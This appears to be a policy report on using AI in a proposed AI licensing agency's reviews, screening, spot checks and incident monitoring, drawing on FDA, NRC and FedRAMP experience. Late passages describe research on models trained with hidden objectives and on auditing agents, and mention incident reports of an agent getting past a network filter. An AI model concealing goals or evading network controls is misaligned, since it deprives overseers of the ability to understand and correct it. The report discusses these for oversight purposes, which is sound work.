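By the time a developer asks to release a model, it has already paid for the training and has customers waiting, which puts pressure on officials to say yes. A training license would let officials refuse earlier, when a refusal would cost the developer much less and there would be no model to steal or misuse.

The agency would have to decide before the new model existed, but it could partly make up for this by using tests of the developer's previous model, along with the developer's record of keeping its promises. This works if abilities grow steadily between models. The British institute called the pace of progress in hacking between April and December 2026 "striking", and had not expected a model to solve its new test at the first attempt. A forecast made in April from the models then available would probably have been too low.

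## Which parts of application review and spot-checking could AI do?

AI could do most of the reading, comparing and arithmetic in reviewing a license application, which would cut the number of reviewers in the running example from 60 to about 33. People would still have to look for dangers that no standard test covers, judge whether a plan is safe and sign the decision. Those jobs take about half the hours, so better software for the other half could never bring the number below 30. Letting AI approve applications by itself would save far more staff but let through about one seriously defective application a year.

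### The steps of one review

The table splits the 400 hours assumed for each application into eight steps. The hours are guesses, since no agency has yet reviewed an application like this.

| Step | What AI would do | What a person would still do | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | List missing items | Decide whether a gap matters | 10 | 1 |
| Consistency across documents | Find claims that conflict | Find out why they conflict | 60 | 6 |
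| Declared FLOP | Recompute the total from the logs | Confirm that the logs are genuine | 20 | 3 |
| Comparison with past applications | List every change | Decide which changes affect safety | 50 | 5 |
| Capability tests | Rerun standard tests | Choose the tests, look for what they miss | 100 | 100 |
| Questions to the applicant | Draft them, with sources | Choose, edit and sign them | 60 | 5 |
| Scoring | Suggest scores, with quotations | Set the scores | 60 | 60 |
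| Decision | Assemble the file | Approve, refuse or attach conditions | 40 | 40 |

Mistakes in a completeness check do little harm. If the system overlooks a submitted document, the applicant will complain, and if it overlooks a gap, a reviewer will probably notice later. Agencies are already buying tools for such routine work. Bloomberg Government's *White House Deploys AI to Speed Environmental Permitting* reports that a Commerce Department agency is spending $2.8 million on AI that will help decide which projects need only a short environmental assessment and will draft boilerplate text.

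Software can check an application for contradictions. For example, the training plan might name three data centers while the security plan covers only two. A reviewer who read the documents weeks apart could miss that, but software can compare every document with every other, which for 30 documents means 435 pairs. A person then has to find out whether the mismatch is a typing error, an old draft or an attempt to hide a site. These comparisons can't catch a false statement that the applicant repeats in every document. For that the agency needs outside evidence, such as cloud bills or the audits that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends, in which third parties with deep access to non-public information verify developers' claims.

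Recomputing the declared FLOP is mostly arithmetic, which ordinary software does more reliably than a language model. AI can help collect the figures, because developers keep logs in different formats and spread one model's training over many files. Suppose an application declares 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the logs also show 6 × 10^24 used on a stretch of training that crashed and that the developer reran. Including that stretch brings the total to 1.01 × 10^26, just over the threshold. AI can find the crashed stretch, but an official has to decide whether it counts under the law.

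The best evidence on comparing old and new filings comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of the safety frameworks in which developers say how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. An AI system built on Anthropic's Claude traced 710 commitments from one version of a framework to the next. It recorded whether each had become stronger, become weaker or disappeared, and whether the developer had announced the change. Zhu then rechecked 244 entries, including all the low-confidence ones that involved a material change. Only 4 were wrong about what had happened to the commitment, but Zhu changed 56 of the answers about whether the developer had announced the change. Most of those 56 moved into a category that Zhu had added after the AI's first pass, so an agency should settle its definitions before it lets software apply them.

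The study has two weaknesses as a template for an agency. No second person coded the entries independently, and the AI came from Anthropic, whose framework has more versions in the collection than any other developer's. An agency could run models from two companies and send the cases where they disagree to a reviewer.

The results also show why an agency should not rely on an applicant's own summary of changes. Developers' accounts did not clearly identify 64 percent of the material changes, and three-quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. In nine cases, a developer replaced a file with a different text but kept the same web address or version label. An agency would therefore need to keep its own copy of every filing and compare the texts itself.

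### Tests, questions and scores

AI can rerun a developer's capability tests and compare the results with the scores in the application. It can also search for ways around a model's safeguards. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a 2026 Institute for Law & AI paper by O'Keefe and Frazier, reports that some developers already use AI this way. But O'Keefe and Frazier point out that some of this work depends on people inventing new kinds of attack. An automated test also measures only what its designer thought of. The table therefore does not reduce the 100 testing hours, which may be too cautious.

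Drafting questions to the applicant is easier to hand over, because a person can read a question before it goes out. In *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*, Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026) proposed a design for nuclear reactor licensing in which the regulator's AI agent would put informal questions directly to the applicant's agent. A named official would have to sign any formal request, which starts a deadline for the reply. Every message would go into a permanent record, and a person would have to write any binding statement for which an agent could not cite a source.

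Dave and colleagues project that this would cut a reactor review from 42 months to 15, and its cost from $89 million to between $21 million and $44 million. If each side used AI only for its own work, the review would still take 21 months and cost at least $54 million. These projections are supported by a working demonstration but no real application. They also rest partly on a finding that 95 percent of 1,236 documents from reactor reviews had no "blocking issue", such as a wait for data from a supplier. An AI model classified the documents, and a document without a blocking issue may still need an engineer's judgment, so the share of work that AI could do is probably well below 95 percent.

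AI could also make review more burdensome by generating too many questions. NuScale's reactor application drew 4,000 formal requests when people had to write them, and software could easily produce more. Applicants would presumably use AI to answer. Evans's *When the AI on Your Drone Waiver Application Meets the AI Reviewing* describes this already happening in aviation, where the FAA and the companies applying for drone waivers both use AI. An official should still decide which questions are worth asking, or two AI systems could fill the file with exchanges that nobody reads.

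The closest experiment on scoring is *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), which used an AI model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for imaginary AI systems, some of which broke the EU's AI Act. Three people with legal training and ten AI models rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to comply. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the median human rating on all but seven excerpts.

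That is a good result, but one point on a five-point scale can be the difference between "unsure" and "probably complies". The weakest model, o3 mini, rated 54 percent of the excerpts higher than the human raters did and fewer than 2 percent lower, so it would have let too much through. Instructing another model to be harsh reduced its leniency but made its ratings less accurate in other ways. Newer models would probably do better, but the human raters agreed only moderately with each other, and one excerpt about credit scoring received a 1 and two 5s. Where experts disagree that much, matching the middle rating doesn't prove a score is right. Each excerpt also concerned a single article of the law, whereas a license application would cover many subjects at once.

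A person can check an AI's score much faster if it comes with evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) shows how this could look, though it scores published frameworks rather than license applications. It gives each criterion a weight and backs the score with quotations and page numbers, which a reviewer could look up in minutes. For example, a criterion about outside vetting carried a weight of 30 percent, and one developer scored 50 percent on it because its commitment was discretionary.

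It might be better for AI to give officials an application's separate scores without adding them up, because a total would tempt them to approve everything above some number. thezvi objected to the scoring system in the Center for AI Policy's draft because a developer should not earn a permit by meeting seven criteria out of ten. A plan that leaves the model weights unguarded ought to fail whatever its total score.

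### How many reviewers AI would save

In the example, AI would cut the review time for each application from 400 hours to 220. The 240 applications would then take 52,800 hours, the work of 33 reviewers. At the nuclear regulator's hourly rate, the cost would fall from about $31 million to $17 million. With 2,400 applications, the agency would need 330 reviewers instead of 600.

Most of the saving comes from the first good system. If better software eliminated the remaining 20 hours of routine work per application, the agency would need only three fewer reviewers, because testing, scoring and deciding would still take 200 hours. The agency could get below 30 reviewers only by changing those steps. For example, it would need 26 if AI halved the testing hours.

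The 20 hours could also be too low, because people have to check what the software produces. Zhu rechecked or sampled 289 of the 710 entries, or 41 percent. If reviewers had to redo the same share of the routine work, it would take them about 81 hours per application, and the agency would need 42 reviewers, still 18 fewer than without the software.

Faster reviews would help most when many applications arrive together. One person could finish a 220-hour review within the 60 days the Center's draft allows. With 60 applications open at once, the agency would need about 50 reviewers instead of 91 to meet the deadline.

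Some of this saving is possible without AI. Virginia's environment agency cut its average permit time from 339 days to about 115 by improving its operations, according to StateTech (2026), and is now turning to AI because its director thinks the agency can't improve further without it. A new agency licensing AI training runs could start with good forms and clear rules about what to submit, which would also make applications easier for software to review.

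The agency could also keep all 60 reviewers and use the saved time for testing and judgment, the hard steps. Each application would then get 380 hours of that work instead of 200. Congress might prefer the smaller budget, but keeping all 60 is probably the better use of AI while there are only 15 developers, because frontier models are hard to assess and the developers' fees could easily pay for the staff.

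### What an AI screen would miss

A screen is a system that reads every application and flags the ones that look defective. Suppose 5 percent of the 240 applications a year, or 12, have a serious defect, and the screen catches 90 percent of those but also flags 20 percent of the sound ones. It would flag about 11 of the 12 defective applications and 46 of the 228 sound ones, about 56 in total (the figures are rounded). Only about one in five flagged applications would be defective. The roughly 184 unflagged applications would include about one defective one a year.

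The cost of that miss depends on the permit:

- A missed defect in a hardware permit might leave a data center poorly guarded. An inspector could still find the problem before anyone exploited it.
- If the defect is in a permit for weights, thieves might copy the model, and no later order could get the copies back.
- A defective training permit could let a developer build a model more dangerous than the one it described. The agency would have another chance to catch it at the deployment stage, if the developer did not use the model internally first.
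- A missed defect in a deployment permit could put a model with weak safeguards in front of millions of users, some of whom might use it to attack a hospital or make a pathogen.

If reviewers still examine all 240 applications and use the flags only to decide where to look first, a missed defect matters less because a person may still find it. It matters much more if the agency automatically approves unflagged applications. Reviewers would then examine only the 56 flagged ones, at 220 hours each, and the agency could manage with about 8 people instead of 33, saving roughly $13 million a year.

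If each miss had a 1 percent chance of leading to a $1 billion incident, the 1.2 misses a year would cost an average of $12 million a year, nearly all of the saving. This assumes human reviewers would have caught all of these defects. If they would have caught only half, the chance would have to be about 2 percent or higher for automatic approval to lose money. Nobody knows the real probability, and a dollar figure leaves out any deaths.

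The agency could also make the screen more sensitive. If it caught 99 percent of defects but flagged 40 percent of sound applications, reviewers would have 103 applications to examine, which would take about 14 people. A defective application would slip through about once in eight years. The extra six reviewers would cost about $3 million a year, and at the same 1 percent chance of disaster, the expected benefit would be about three times that. But only about one in nine flagged applications would be defective, and too many false alarms can make reviewers careless.

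In these calculations, the screen's misses are random. But a developer that learned what the screen looks for could write its applications to pass, and then the defective ones would be the most likely to get through.

### Approval by a person or by software

The main argument for having a human decide every application is that someone must answer for the decision. Congress gives licensing power to officials, and rejected applicants, or people harmed by a model the agency approved, need to know who decided and why. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on administrative law, which requires agencies to give their true reasons rather than plausible ones they thought of afterwards. He suggests that some decisions may be too important to delegate to AI. An AI system may not be able to explain reliably why it reached a result, and a union official quoted by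 Government Executive (2026) warned that a court reviewing such a "black box" might doubt that the agency had reasoned at all.

Agencies that use AI for enforcement have kept the final decisions for themselves. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for example, intends to have AI draft enforcement actions but regards the final determination as a job for government, according to the National Law Review.

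A human decision also takes little staff time when there are few applications. The table lists 40 hours for this step, so removing it would save only six of the 33 reviewers. In those 40 hours, an official could read the tests, question the reviewers and write the reasons for the decision. An official who signed whatever the AI recommended would not be checking it, so the agency should measure how often its officials disagree with the AI. If they never did, the human step would probably not be working.

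The case for automatic approval is stronger for small changes and low-risk systems. thezvi wondered whether officials would quickly approve trivial changes while paying attention to dangerous ones. Software could help by handling the trivial cases without an official. O'Keefe and Frazier quote a proposal by John Nay and Troy Paredes for government AI agents that would tell a company within minutes whether a planned activity is approved, needs more information, raises concerns or requires human judgment. The Cato Institute wants developers to be able to release a model once they complete a predetermined checklist, which software can apply more consistently than officials can.

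Automatic approval would make the most difference with 150 developers. In the earlier example, they filed 2,160 short forms, of which 108 described systems that needed a full review. The same 90 percent screen would let only about 11 of those 108 through. It would flag about 508 forms in all, which one official could check in less than a year at two hours each. But a two-page form contains very little information, so to catch 90 percent, the screen would have to look up the applicant's chips, cloud use and earlier models in other records.

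Wrongly delaying a weather model does more harm than wrongly approving it, so for low-risk systems the software could approve applications and leave refusals to people. For a frontier model, wrongful approval is the worse mistake, so the software could delay an application, but only an official should be able to approve it. Automatic approvals would be safest when the agency could easily undo them, as with a small addition of chips to a site it had already inspected, and when inspectors later checked a random sample.

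### Choosing spot checks

AI could also flag suspicious reports for an agency to inspect first. It would compare each quarterly compute report with outside records such as cloud bills, rank the reports and give its reasons for each ranking. The National Law Review reports that the EPA is trying something similar with surveillance video, using an AI tool to mark segments and still images for its agents to review.

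Caputo thinks assigning scarce testers is one of the tasks people could reasonably delegate to AI, although his example is a developer's own red-teaming. AI may be better than people at combining large amounts of data about where risks come from, and less attached to old assumptions. He would require the system to explain its choices and a person to approve any very large shift. In a licensing agency, a person should also set the number of inspections and the share chosen at random. An ordinary lottery should draw the random ones, because nobody could be sure that an AI's picks were random.

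The random inspections would also show whether the AI chose well. If inspectors found false reports no more often among the AI's choices than among the random ones, the ranking would be worthless. But an agency with 15 developers would see very few false reports. If three of the 48 reports each year were false and inspectors checked 10 at random, they would find about three false reports over five years, far too few to train or judge a system. The ranking would have to start from rules that people wrote, and officials would have to test it on false reports they had made up.

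A system that learned from past inspections could mislead the agency. If inspectors visited one developer more often, they would find more problems there, and the system would recommend more visits to that developer. Problems at the other developers would look rarer than they were.

### Reading continuous reports

Some information would arrive throughout the year. If all 60 models in the running example needed the monthly tests in the Center's draft, the agency would receive 720 reports a year, few enough for people to read. Power meters would produce too much data for people to read, and a detector with about three false alarms a day could produce more than 1,000 a year at a single site. AI could group the alarms, discard those with an innocent explanation on file and pass on only those that lasted for hours.

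AI could compare incident reports from different developers. A single report of an agent getting past a network filter may look minor, but AI could detect that three developers had described the same method within a month. It could also search a developer's old agent logs for other cases, which might have uncovered the entry into the Australian Medicare portal sooner. The agency should use different software from the developer's own monitor, since a copy of that monitor would probably miss the same things. An official would still have to be on call, because a report of lost control might require an emergency order the same day.

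AI could also answer developers' questions between applications. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that a company's AI could ask the agency's AI for guidance and get a reply almost immediately. The agency could design the system so that officials read the confidential details only if a dispute arose. That would protect trade secrets, but it would also keep officials from seeing which plans developers were most unsure about. A weekly summary without names could give them some of that information.

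### Duties that start when AI makes them cheap

O'Keefe and Frazier focus mainly on the developer's side. They expect AI to run safety tests, watch for incidents, file reports and correspond with regulators, making rules cheaper to follow as AI improves. They say they generally disagree about how much to regulate AI, but they agree that cheaper compliance would bring the two sides closer. Some costs would remain, because AI agents can't guard a data center's doors or shorten a legally required waiting period.

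Their most original idea is the "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a legal duty until AI can carry it out cheaply. Their example is a fine for exporting, without permission, the weights of a model that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and would greatly help an untrained person make a pathogen. Working out whether a model is that dangerous now takes human experts, which a small company may not be able to afford. The law would therefore take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found an automated test that met four conditions:

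- It can determine whether the law covers a model.
- It is wrong no more than 1 percent of the time in either direction.
- Every company subject to the law can buy it on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model.
- It produces a summary that a person can easily check.

The trigger would cap each company's costs, whereas a compute threshold only ensures that the companies paying are large. AI companies would also know that there will be a market for such a test, which might make one available sooner. The price limit is less than a tenth of what a 400-hour review would cost.

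Models might become able to help make a pathogen before anyone has built the test. O'Keefe and Frazier concede this, and say the idea suits policymakers who worry more about regulating too early than too late. The Secretary would also decide when the conditions had been met, so an administration that disliked the law could delay it indefinitely. O'Keefe and Frazier also warn that someone could misuse the test by training a model to score as high as possible on the ability to engineer pathogens. The agency would want to keep the test under tight control, but the third condition requires it to be available to every company the law covers.

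Proving that a test meets the 1 percent standard is also very hard. To be 95 percent confident that a test misses no more than 1 percent of dangerous models, an agency would have to try it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and have it catch every one. Nobody has that many such models or should build them. Checks of ordinary paperwork are easier to test, because officials can insert errors into sound applications, such as a wrong FLOP total or a missing data center. A trigger would therefore work better for duties like filing compute reports than for the pathogen test in the example.

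O'Keefe and Frazier also propose rewarding companies that use approved compliance software, for example with fewer or less intrusive inspections. Companies that gave the software incomplete or misleading information would lose the benefit. This would be risky for a licensing agency if many developers used the same product, because the software would miss the same problems at all of them while inspectors visited less often. The agency could reduce only the inspections that repeat what the software already checks, such as adding up compute logs, and keep the same number of random visits.

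## How has AI performed in government agencies' review work?

Federal agencies report that AI saves them a lot of time in reviews, but nearly all the figures come from the agencies themselves, and none measures whether their decisions got better or worse. In its first weeks, the Food and Drug Administration's AI assistant cited studies that did not exist. Reactor reviews at the nuclear regulator sped up mainly because of changes that began before it had AI tools. The most useful model for a new licensing agency is a cloud security program in which software checks evidence that companies supply in a standard format. That program relies more on ordinary software than on AI.

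| Agency and task | Reported result | Who reported it | Evidence on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, summarizing and comparing documents | Two to three days' work in six minutes | One reviewer, quoted by the commissioner | Staff reported invented studies |
| FDA, removing trade secrets from released files | 98 percent accuracy | FDA officials | Only that figure |
| Nuclear regulator, license reviews | Months saved | The agency's chief data officer | None given |
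| Energy Department, drafting part of a reactor application | 208 pages in a day, compared with four to six weeks | The department | One expert likened it to a first draft |
| FedRAMP 20x, cloud security | Weeks instead of months | The agency that runs it | Outside assessors check each service |

### The FDA's assistant for reviewers

The FDA launched Elsa, a chatbot for its staff, on June 2, 2025. According to *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026), Elsa's first uses included summarizing reports of side effects, comparing drug labels, reviewing clinical trial plans and identifying high-priority inspection sites. These tasks closely resemble the document comparison and spot-check selection that AI might do for a licensing agency.

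The best-known claim about Elsa comes from one person. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said in a video that a scientific reviewer had told him that "what took him two to three days now takes six minutes", according to BioSpace's *FDA's AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality*. Law360's *FDA's AI Launch Raises Training And Accuracy Concerns* quotes an FDA official, Jinzhong Liu, making a similar claim about a trial in May. A law firm's client alert, Wagner's *FDA's AI Tool Can Now Review Your Submission in Six Minutes*, later applied the figure to a whole submission in its title. But the reviewer was describing one task, and some applications run to more than 500,000 pages, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA aims for 'rapid or instant' drug reviews*.

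The six minutes also don't seem to include the time spent checking the answer. If a reviewer would take two days to write a summary and takes one day to check every citation in the AI's version, the AI saves one day.

RAPS's *FDA*, a June 2025 news story from a professional society for regulatory staff, reported officials' assurance that Elsa, the agency's generative AI tool, could not hallucinate, or make things up, when it worked from a library of documents. In July, three FDA employees told CNN that Elsa had cited nonexistent studies or misrepresented real ones. One current employee said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable", according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents* reported that Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's head of AI, then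 conceded that Elsa could hallucinate like other language models.

The officials' assurance was partly reasonable. A model that answers from a fixed set of documents is less likely to invent a source than one that answers from memory, but it can still misdescribe a real one. At the time, Elsa could not open many of the documents reviewers needed, according to NBC Palm Springs (2025), so staff may often have asked it questions that none of its documents covered.

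Days after the FDA launched its Elsa AI tool, Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* that some staff considered it accurate and helpful while others said it could give wrong answers. Interviews like these show that errors happened, but not how often.

The FDA has changed Elsa since then. In December 2025 it gave all staff access to AI agents, and in March 2026 it replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini. On May 6 it launched Elsa 4.0 with HALO, a platform that brings more than 40 separate data systems into one place. Staff had been uploading documents to each chat by hand, but the FDA (2026) says Elsa will now be able to search the agency's records directly. This addresses the complaint about missing documents but doesn't show that Elsa makes up less information, and nobody seems to have published an independent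 test of its accuracy.

The FDA's main safeguard is its staff, who it says verify all inputs, analytic processes and "output implementation". Wagner reports internal data showing that more than 70 percent of staff use Elsa voluntarily. This suggests that they find it useful, but it is weak evidence that Elsa is accurate, because staff may not notice its mistakes.

Athni warns that reviewers who rely on AI to gather and combine evidence may gradually lose the skill to notice its errors, and that sudden staff cuts, such as the FDA's loss of about 3,500 employees in April 2025, could leave too few people to check its work. With everything on one platform, a single mistake in finding or combining data could spread into several parts of a review.

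Another FDA figure is more modest and easier to believe. Officials told a conference in 2026 that staff used to spend about half their time gathering the information they needed, according to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*. If so, even a perfect search tool could at most halve review hours. That limit is close to the reduction in the running example, in which AI cut each application from 400 hours to 220.

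The officials also said that AI was 98 percent accurate at blacking out confidential business information in files released to the public. At that rate, about 20 of every 1,000 decisions would be wrong. Some errors would hide harmless text and others would reveal a trade secret, so a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of the harm. An agency that holds details of how developers protect their model weights would want to count the two kinds of error separately.

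As of October 2025, Elsa was not yet involved in regulatory decisions, according to the journal article *Reimagining drug regulation in the age of AI*. Any time it has saved has therefore been in preparing decisions. Its direction is uncertain because Makary, Walsh and the acting chief information officer had all left by July 2026. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the acting commissioner still calls AI a top priority, but that Tala Fakhouri, a specialist in AI and drug regulation, finds it unclear who now governs the agency-wide work.

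### Nuclear license reviews

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now has its 18-month deadline for new reactors, has been getting faster. NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*, a web page from December 2025, lists six completed safety reviews with the time the agency had planned and the time it took:

| Review | Planned months | Actual months |
|---|---|---|
| Kairos Hermes 1 | 21 | 18 |
| Kairos Hermes 2 | 14 | 10 |
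| Abilene Christian University research reactor | 22 | 21 |
| Columbia-class submarine reactor | 14 | 10 |
| NuScale US460 design | 24 | 22 |
| TerraPower Kemmerer 1 | 27 | 18 |

Together the six reviews took 99 months instead of 122, or 19 percent less time. Little of that saving can be due to AI. The NRC introduced its in-house chatbot, SimplifAI, in August 2025, after it had finished at least four of the reviews and most of TerraPower's. The NRC credits other changes, such as reusing environmental information from the first Kairos review in the second. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) attributes savings of up to eight months on construction permits to running reviews in parallel, better management and earlier work with the NRC's expert advisory committee.

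In June 2026, Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, said that AI was cutting months off reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). That could be true of some reviews, but the agency had been using AI on a small scale. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* reported in March that the agency's official list had four uses of AI, most of them still pilots, and that Sall thought moving too fast would set the agency back. The NRC's page describes trying the chatbot on one application for a uranium enrichment plant and using Microsoft's Copilot to research precedents and compare documents. To show that such tools saved months, the agency would have to separate their effect from that of all the other changes it made at the same time.

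Those other changes appear to be large. The NRC has proposed a rule that would let many new reactors rely on one general environmental study. Without any AI, it expects the rule to save up to 40 percent of the staff effort on each application's environmental review, or roughly 6,000 hours, which is almost four years of work for one reviewer.

Reviewing an advanced reactor still takes a long time. The NRC set an 18-month schedule for four reactors at Long Mott in Texas. Its *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026) shows that staff finished their technical review in October 2026, relying on information the applicant had submitted as late as September, which no software could have reviewed earlier.

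The NRC's managers seem to have sensible expectations. According to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*, the agency's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, said in September that she would judge AI by whether inspectors spent less time on administration and reviewers found information faster, without any loss in the quality or independence of decisions. The months and budgets on the agency's web page measure only speed and cost. A drop in quality might not show up until a reactor is running, years later.

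The quality of reviews also depends on the experience of the people checking the software. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. AI may especially help new reviewers learn the job, but they are also less likely to notice its mistakes.

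### AI that writes the application

The most specific result in nuclear licensing concerns preparing applications rather than reviewing them. In early 2026, the Energy Department and its partners used software from the company Everstar to turn a safety document, written for the department's own approval process, into a chapter of an NRC license application. The software produced 208 pages in about a day, a job that would normally take a team four to six weeks, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026).

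An expert who read the chapter called it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first draft. The comparison leaves out the time needed to correct the draft. According to Nuclear News, one of the team's next priorities is a tool for recording and resolving discrepancies, so the draft presumably had some. The NRC took part, and NRC official Nicholas Buggs said that experts check every output of the AI tools the agency uses, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*.

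The software also had an easier job than writing an application from scratch, since it was moving existing facts into a different format. Software could probably do the same with the safety frameworks and test results that many AI developers already publish, rearranging them into the agency's form. That would make applying cheaper, especially for smaller developers, but the agency would still have to check the facts.

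Projections of much larger savings rest on weaker evidence. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, extends his team's proposal for linked AI agents to all federal paperwork, which he estimates costs $426.5 billion a year, and claims savings approaching 1 percent of the American economy. One percent is roughly $300 billion, so the method would have to cut that cost by about 70 percent. The total includes tax returns and benefit claims, which have little in common with reactor reviews.

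### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP is the program that decides whether a cloud service is secure enough for federal agencies to use. Under its older process, a company wrote hundreds of pages describing its security, hired an outside assessor and found an agency willing to sponsor it. This often took more than a year. In March 2025 the General Services Administration, which runs the program, announced a new route called FedRAMP 20x.

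Under 20x, a company shows that it meets a list of security indicators, drawing much of the evidence directly from its own systems in a form that software can read. One indicator is whether staff accounts use a login method that resists phishing. The company supplies data showing how the accounts are set up, rather than a written description, and software can test the data again the next day. The program aimed to check at least 80 percent of requirements automatically. An independent assessor still examines whether the company's checks measure what they should.

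The General Services Administration says that automation cuts authorization from months to weeks. The claim is plausible, but the agency also dropped the need for a sponsor and began with services that hold less sensitive data. Both changes would have shortened the process even without automation. Faster approval also doesn't prove that the services are as secure as those approved under the older route, and testing that would take years of comparing breaches.

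Most of the automatic checking doesn't need a language model. A rule such as "every administrator account must use a hardware key" is either met or not, and a short program can test it against a list of accounts without making anything up. AI might help a company assemble the evidence or write the tests, but the result does not depend on a model's judgment.

### What independent auditors have checked

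Government auditors have mostly examined how agencies plan for AI and said little about whether its answers are correct, so an agency can do well on these audits even if its AI tools often make mistakes. *Strategic Plan*, a November 2026 Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit of the FDA's technology planning, found that the FDA fully followed six of eight recommended planning practices. For one of five large investments, the agency could not show that it used its performance measures to improve the project. MeriTalk's *GAO Urges USDA and FDA to Step Up Food Sector Cyber Preparedness* adds that the FDA tracked the challenge of adopting AI only indirectly.

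The Small Business Administration, which lends to small firms, did worse. Its inspector general found that the agency had no finished AI strategy, no policy on generative AI and no working governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. The agency also hired the data company Palantir for $300,000 to test software that looks for fraud in pandemic loans, and left the project off its public list of AI uses.

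The inspector general thought the fraud software belonged in the government's "high-impact" category, which brings stricter safeguards. Managers disagreed, even though the software could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent. A licensing agency could face the same dispute over screening software that only chooses which applications get a closer look. Its misses would affect safety even if it never rejected an application. Congress could settle the question in advance by listing such software as high-impact in the law.

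### Tests on technical documents

Researchers have measured accuracy more carefully than the agencies have, although the clearest results are for models from 2025. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), Son, Hong and colleagues gave AI models 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21 percent of the errors, and only about 6 percent of the problems it reported matched one of these errors. Over eight runs, the models rarely found the same errors again.

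Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, got a much better result with a checker built on OpenAI's newer GPT-5. It looked for mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and tables that contradicted the text. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263, or 83 percent. They considered most of the mistakes minor.

The newer model explains part of the gap, but the two studies also scored mistakes differently. Bianchi and colleagues counted any real mistake, while Son and colleagues counted only the serious errors already on their list. The 83 percent figure doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed. Together, the results suggest that in 2025 AI was already good at finding small, checkable errors but much worse at finding the ones that undermine a paper's conclusion.

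A licensing agency would care most about the second kind. The running example assumed an AI screen that caught 90 percent of the year's 12 defective applications, but a screen with o3's 21 percent detection rate would catch two or three. Models have improved a lot since then, and a data center missing from an application is easier to catch than a subtle flaw in a published experiment. But the agency should measure its screen's actual detection rate before relying on the 90 percent figure.

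Comparing two versions of a text is easier for AI because the texts contain everything it needs. In Zhu's study of safety frameworks, the AI rarely misjudged what had happened to a commitment from one version to the next, so a new agency could use AI for this kind of work first.

### Tests of AI that audits other models

Auditing a model is harder than reading a document, because the auditor often doesn't know what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a goal it would not reveal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions, as an ordinary customer would, and failed.

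Anthropic then gave the same problem to an AI agent. It found the hidden goal in 13 percent of its attempts, and in 42 percent when another system combined the results of many parallel investigations. Agents are cheap to run in bulk, so an agency could make hundreds of attempts on each model. But someone would still have to decide which of the agents' theories was right, and a failed search would be poor evidence that a model had no hidden goal.

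*AuditBench* (2026), a later set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, shows that the success of an audit depends heavily on how the model was trained. Investigating agents found some behaviours far more easily than others, and tools that worked well by themselves often did not help an agent that had to choose when to use them. An agency would therefore need to test its auditing software on many kinds of model, including some that the software's designers had not seen.

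The researchers in these experiments knew when an auditor was right because they had planted the hidden behaviour themselves. A regulator lacks that advantage, but it could ask independent researchers to prepare models with known flaws, then use those models to test both its software and its private auditors.

### What a new agency could reuse

The FDA and the NRC have decades of past applications and settled standards, and much of their AI's usefulness comes from searching that material. A new AI agency would start with no precedents. In the running example, it would have 240 decisions after a year, covering only 15 developers and four kinds of permit. Those would be enough to compare a developer's new filing with its previous one, but too few to show how officials usually treat an unusual case.

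One advantage of a new agency is that it could require every filing in one format and keep them all in one database from the first day. The FDA had to merge more than 40 old systems before Elsa, its AI tool, could search its records properly.

The lack of experienced staff is a bigger problem. The FDA and the NRC adopted AI after many of their reviewers had learned the work without it. A new agency's reviewers would be learning to judge frontier models and to check the AI at the same time. It would be safer if, in the first year, they read at least some applications before seeing the AI's comments. The agency would also learn which errors the software misses and which ones people miss.

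A licensing agency would have to repeat its tests whenever its AI software changed. The FDA replaced the model behind Elsa less than a year after launch, and an error rate measured on the old model would not apply to the new one. Another difficulty is that the companies most likely to supply the agency's AI are also the ones applying for licenses.

FedRAMP's method probably carries over best, because an agency could also use data to check some requirements of a license to train an AI model. A developer could report how many chips it has at each site, the running total of compute for each model, which accounts can copy the weights and whether every stored copy is encrypted. Software could check these reports daily and alert the agency when a model's total compute had grown by half, if that much growth required a new application.

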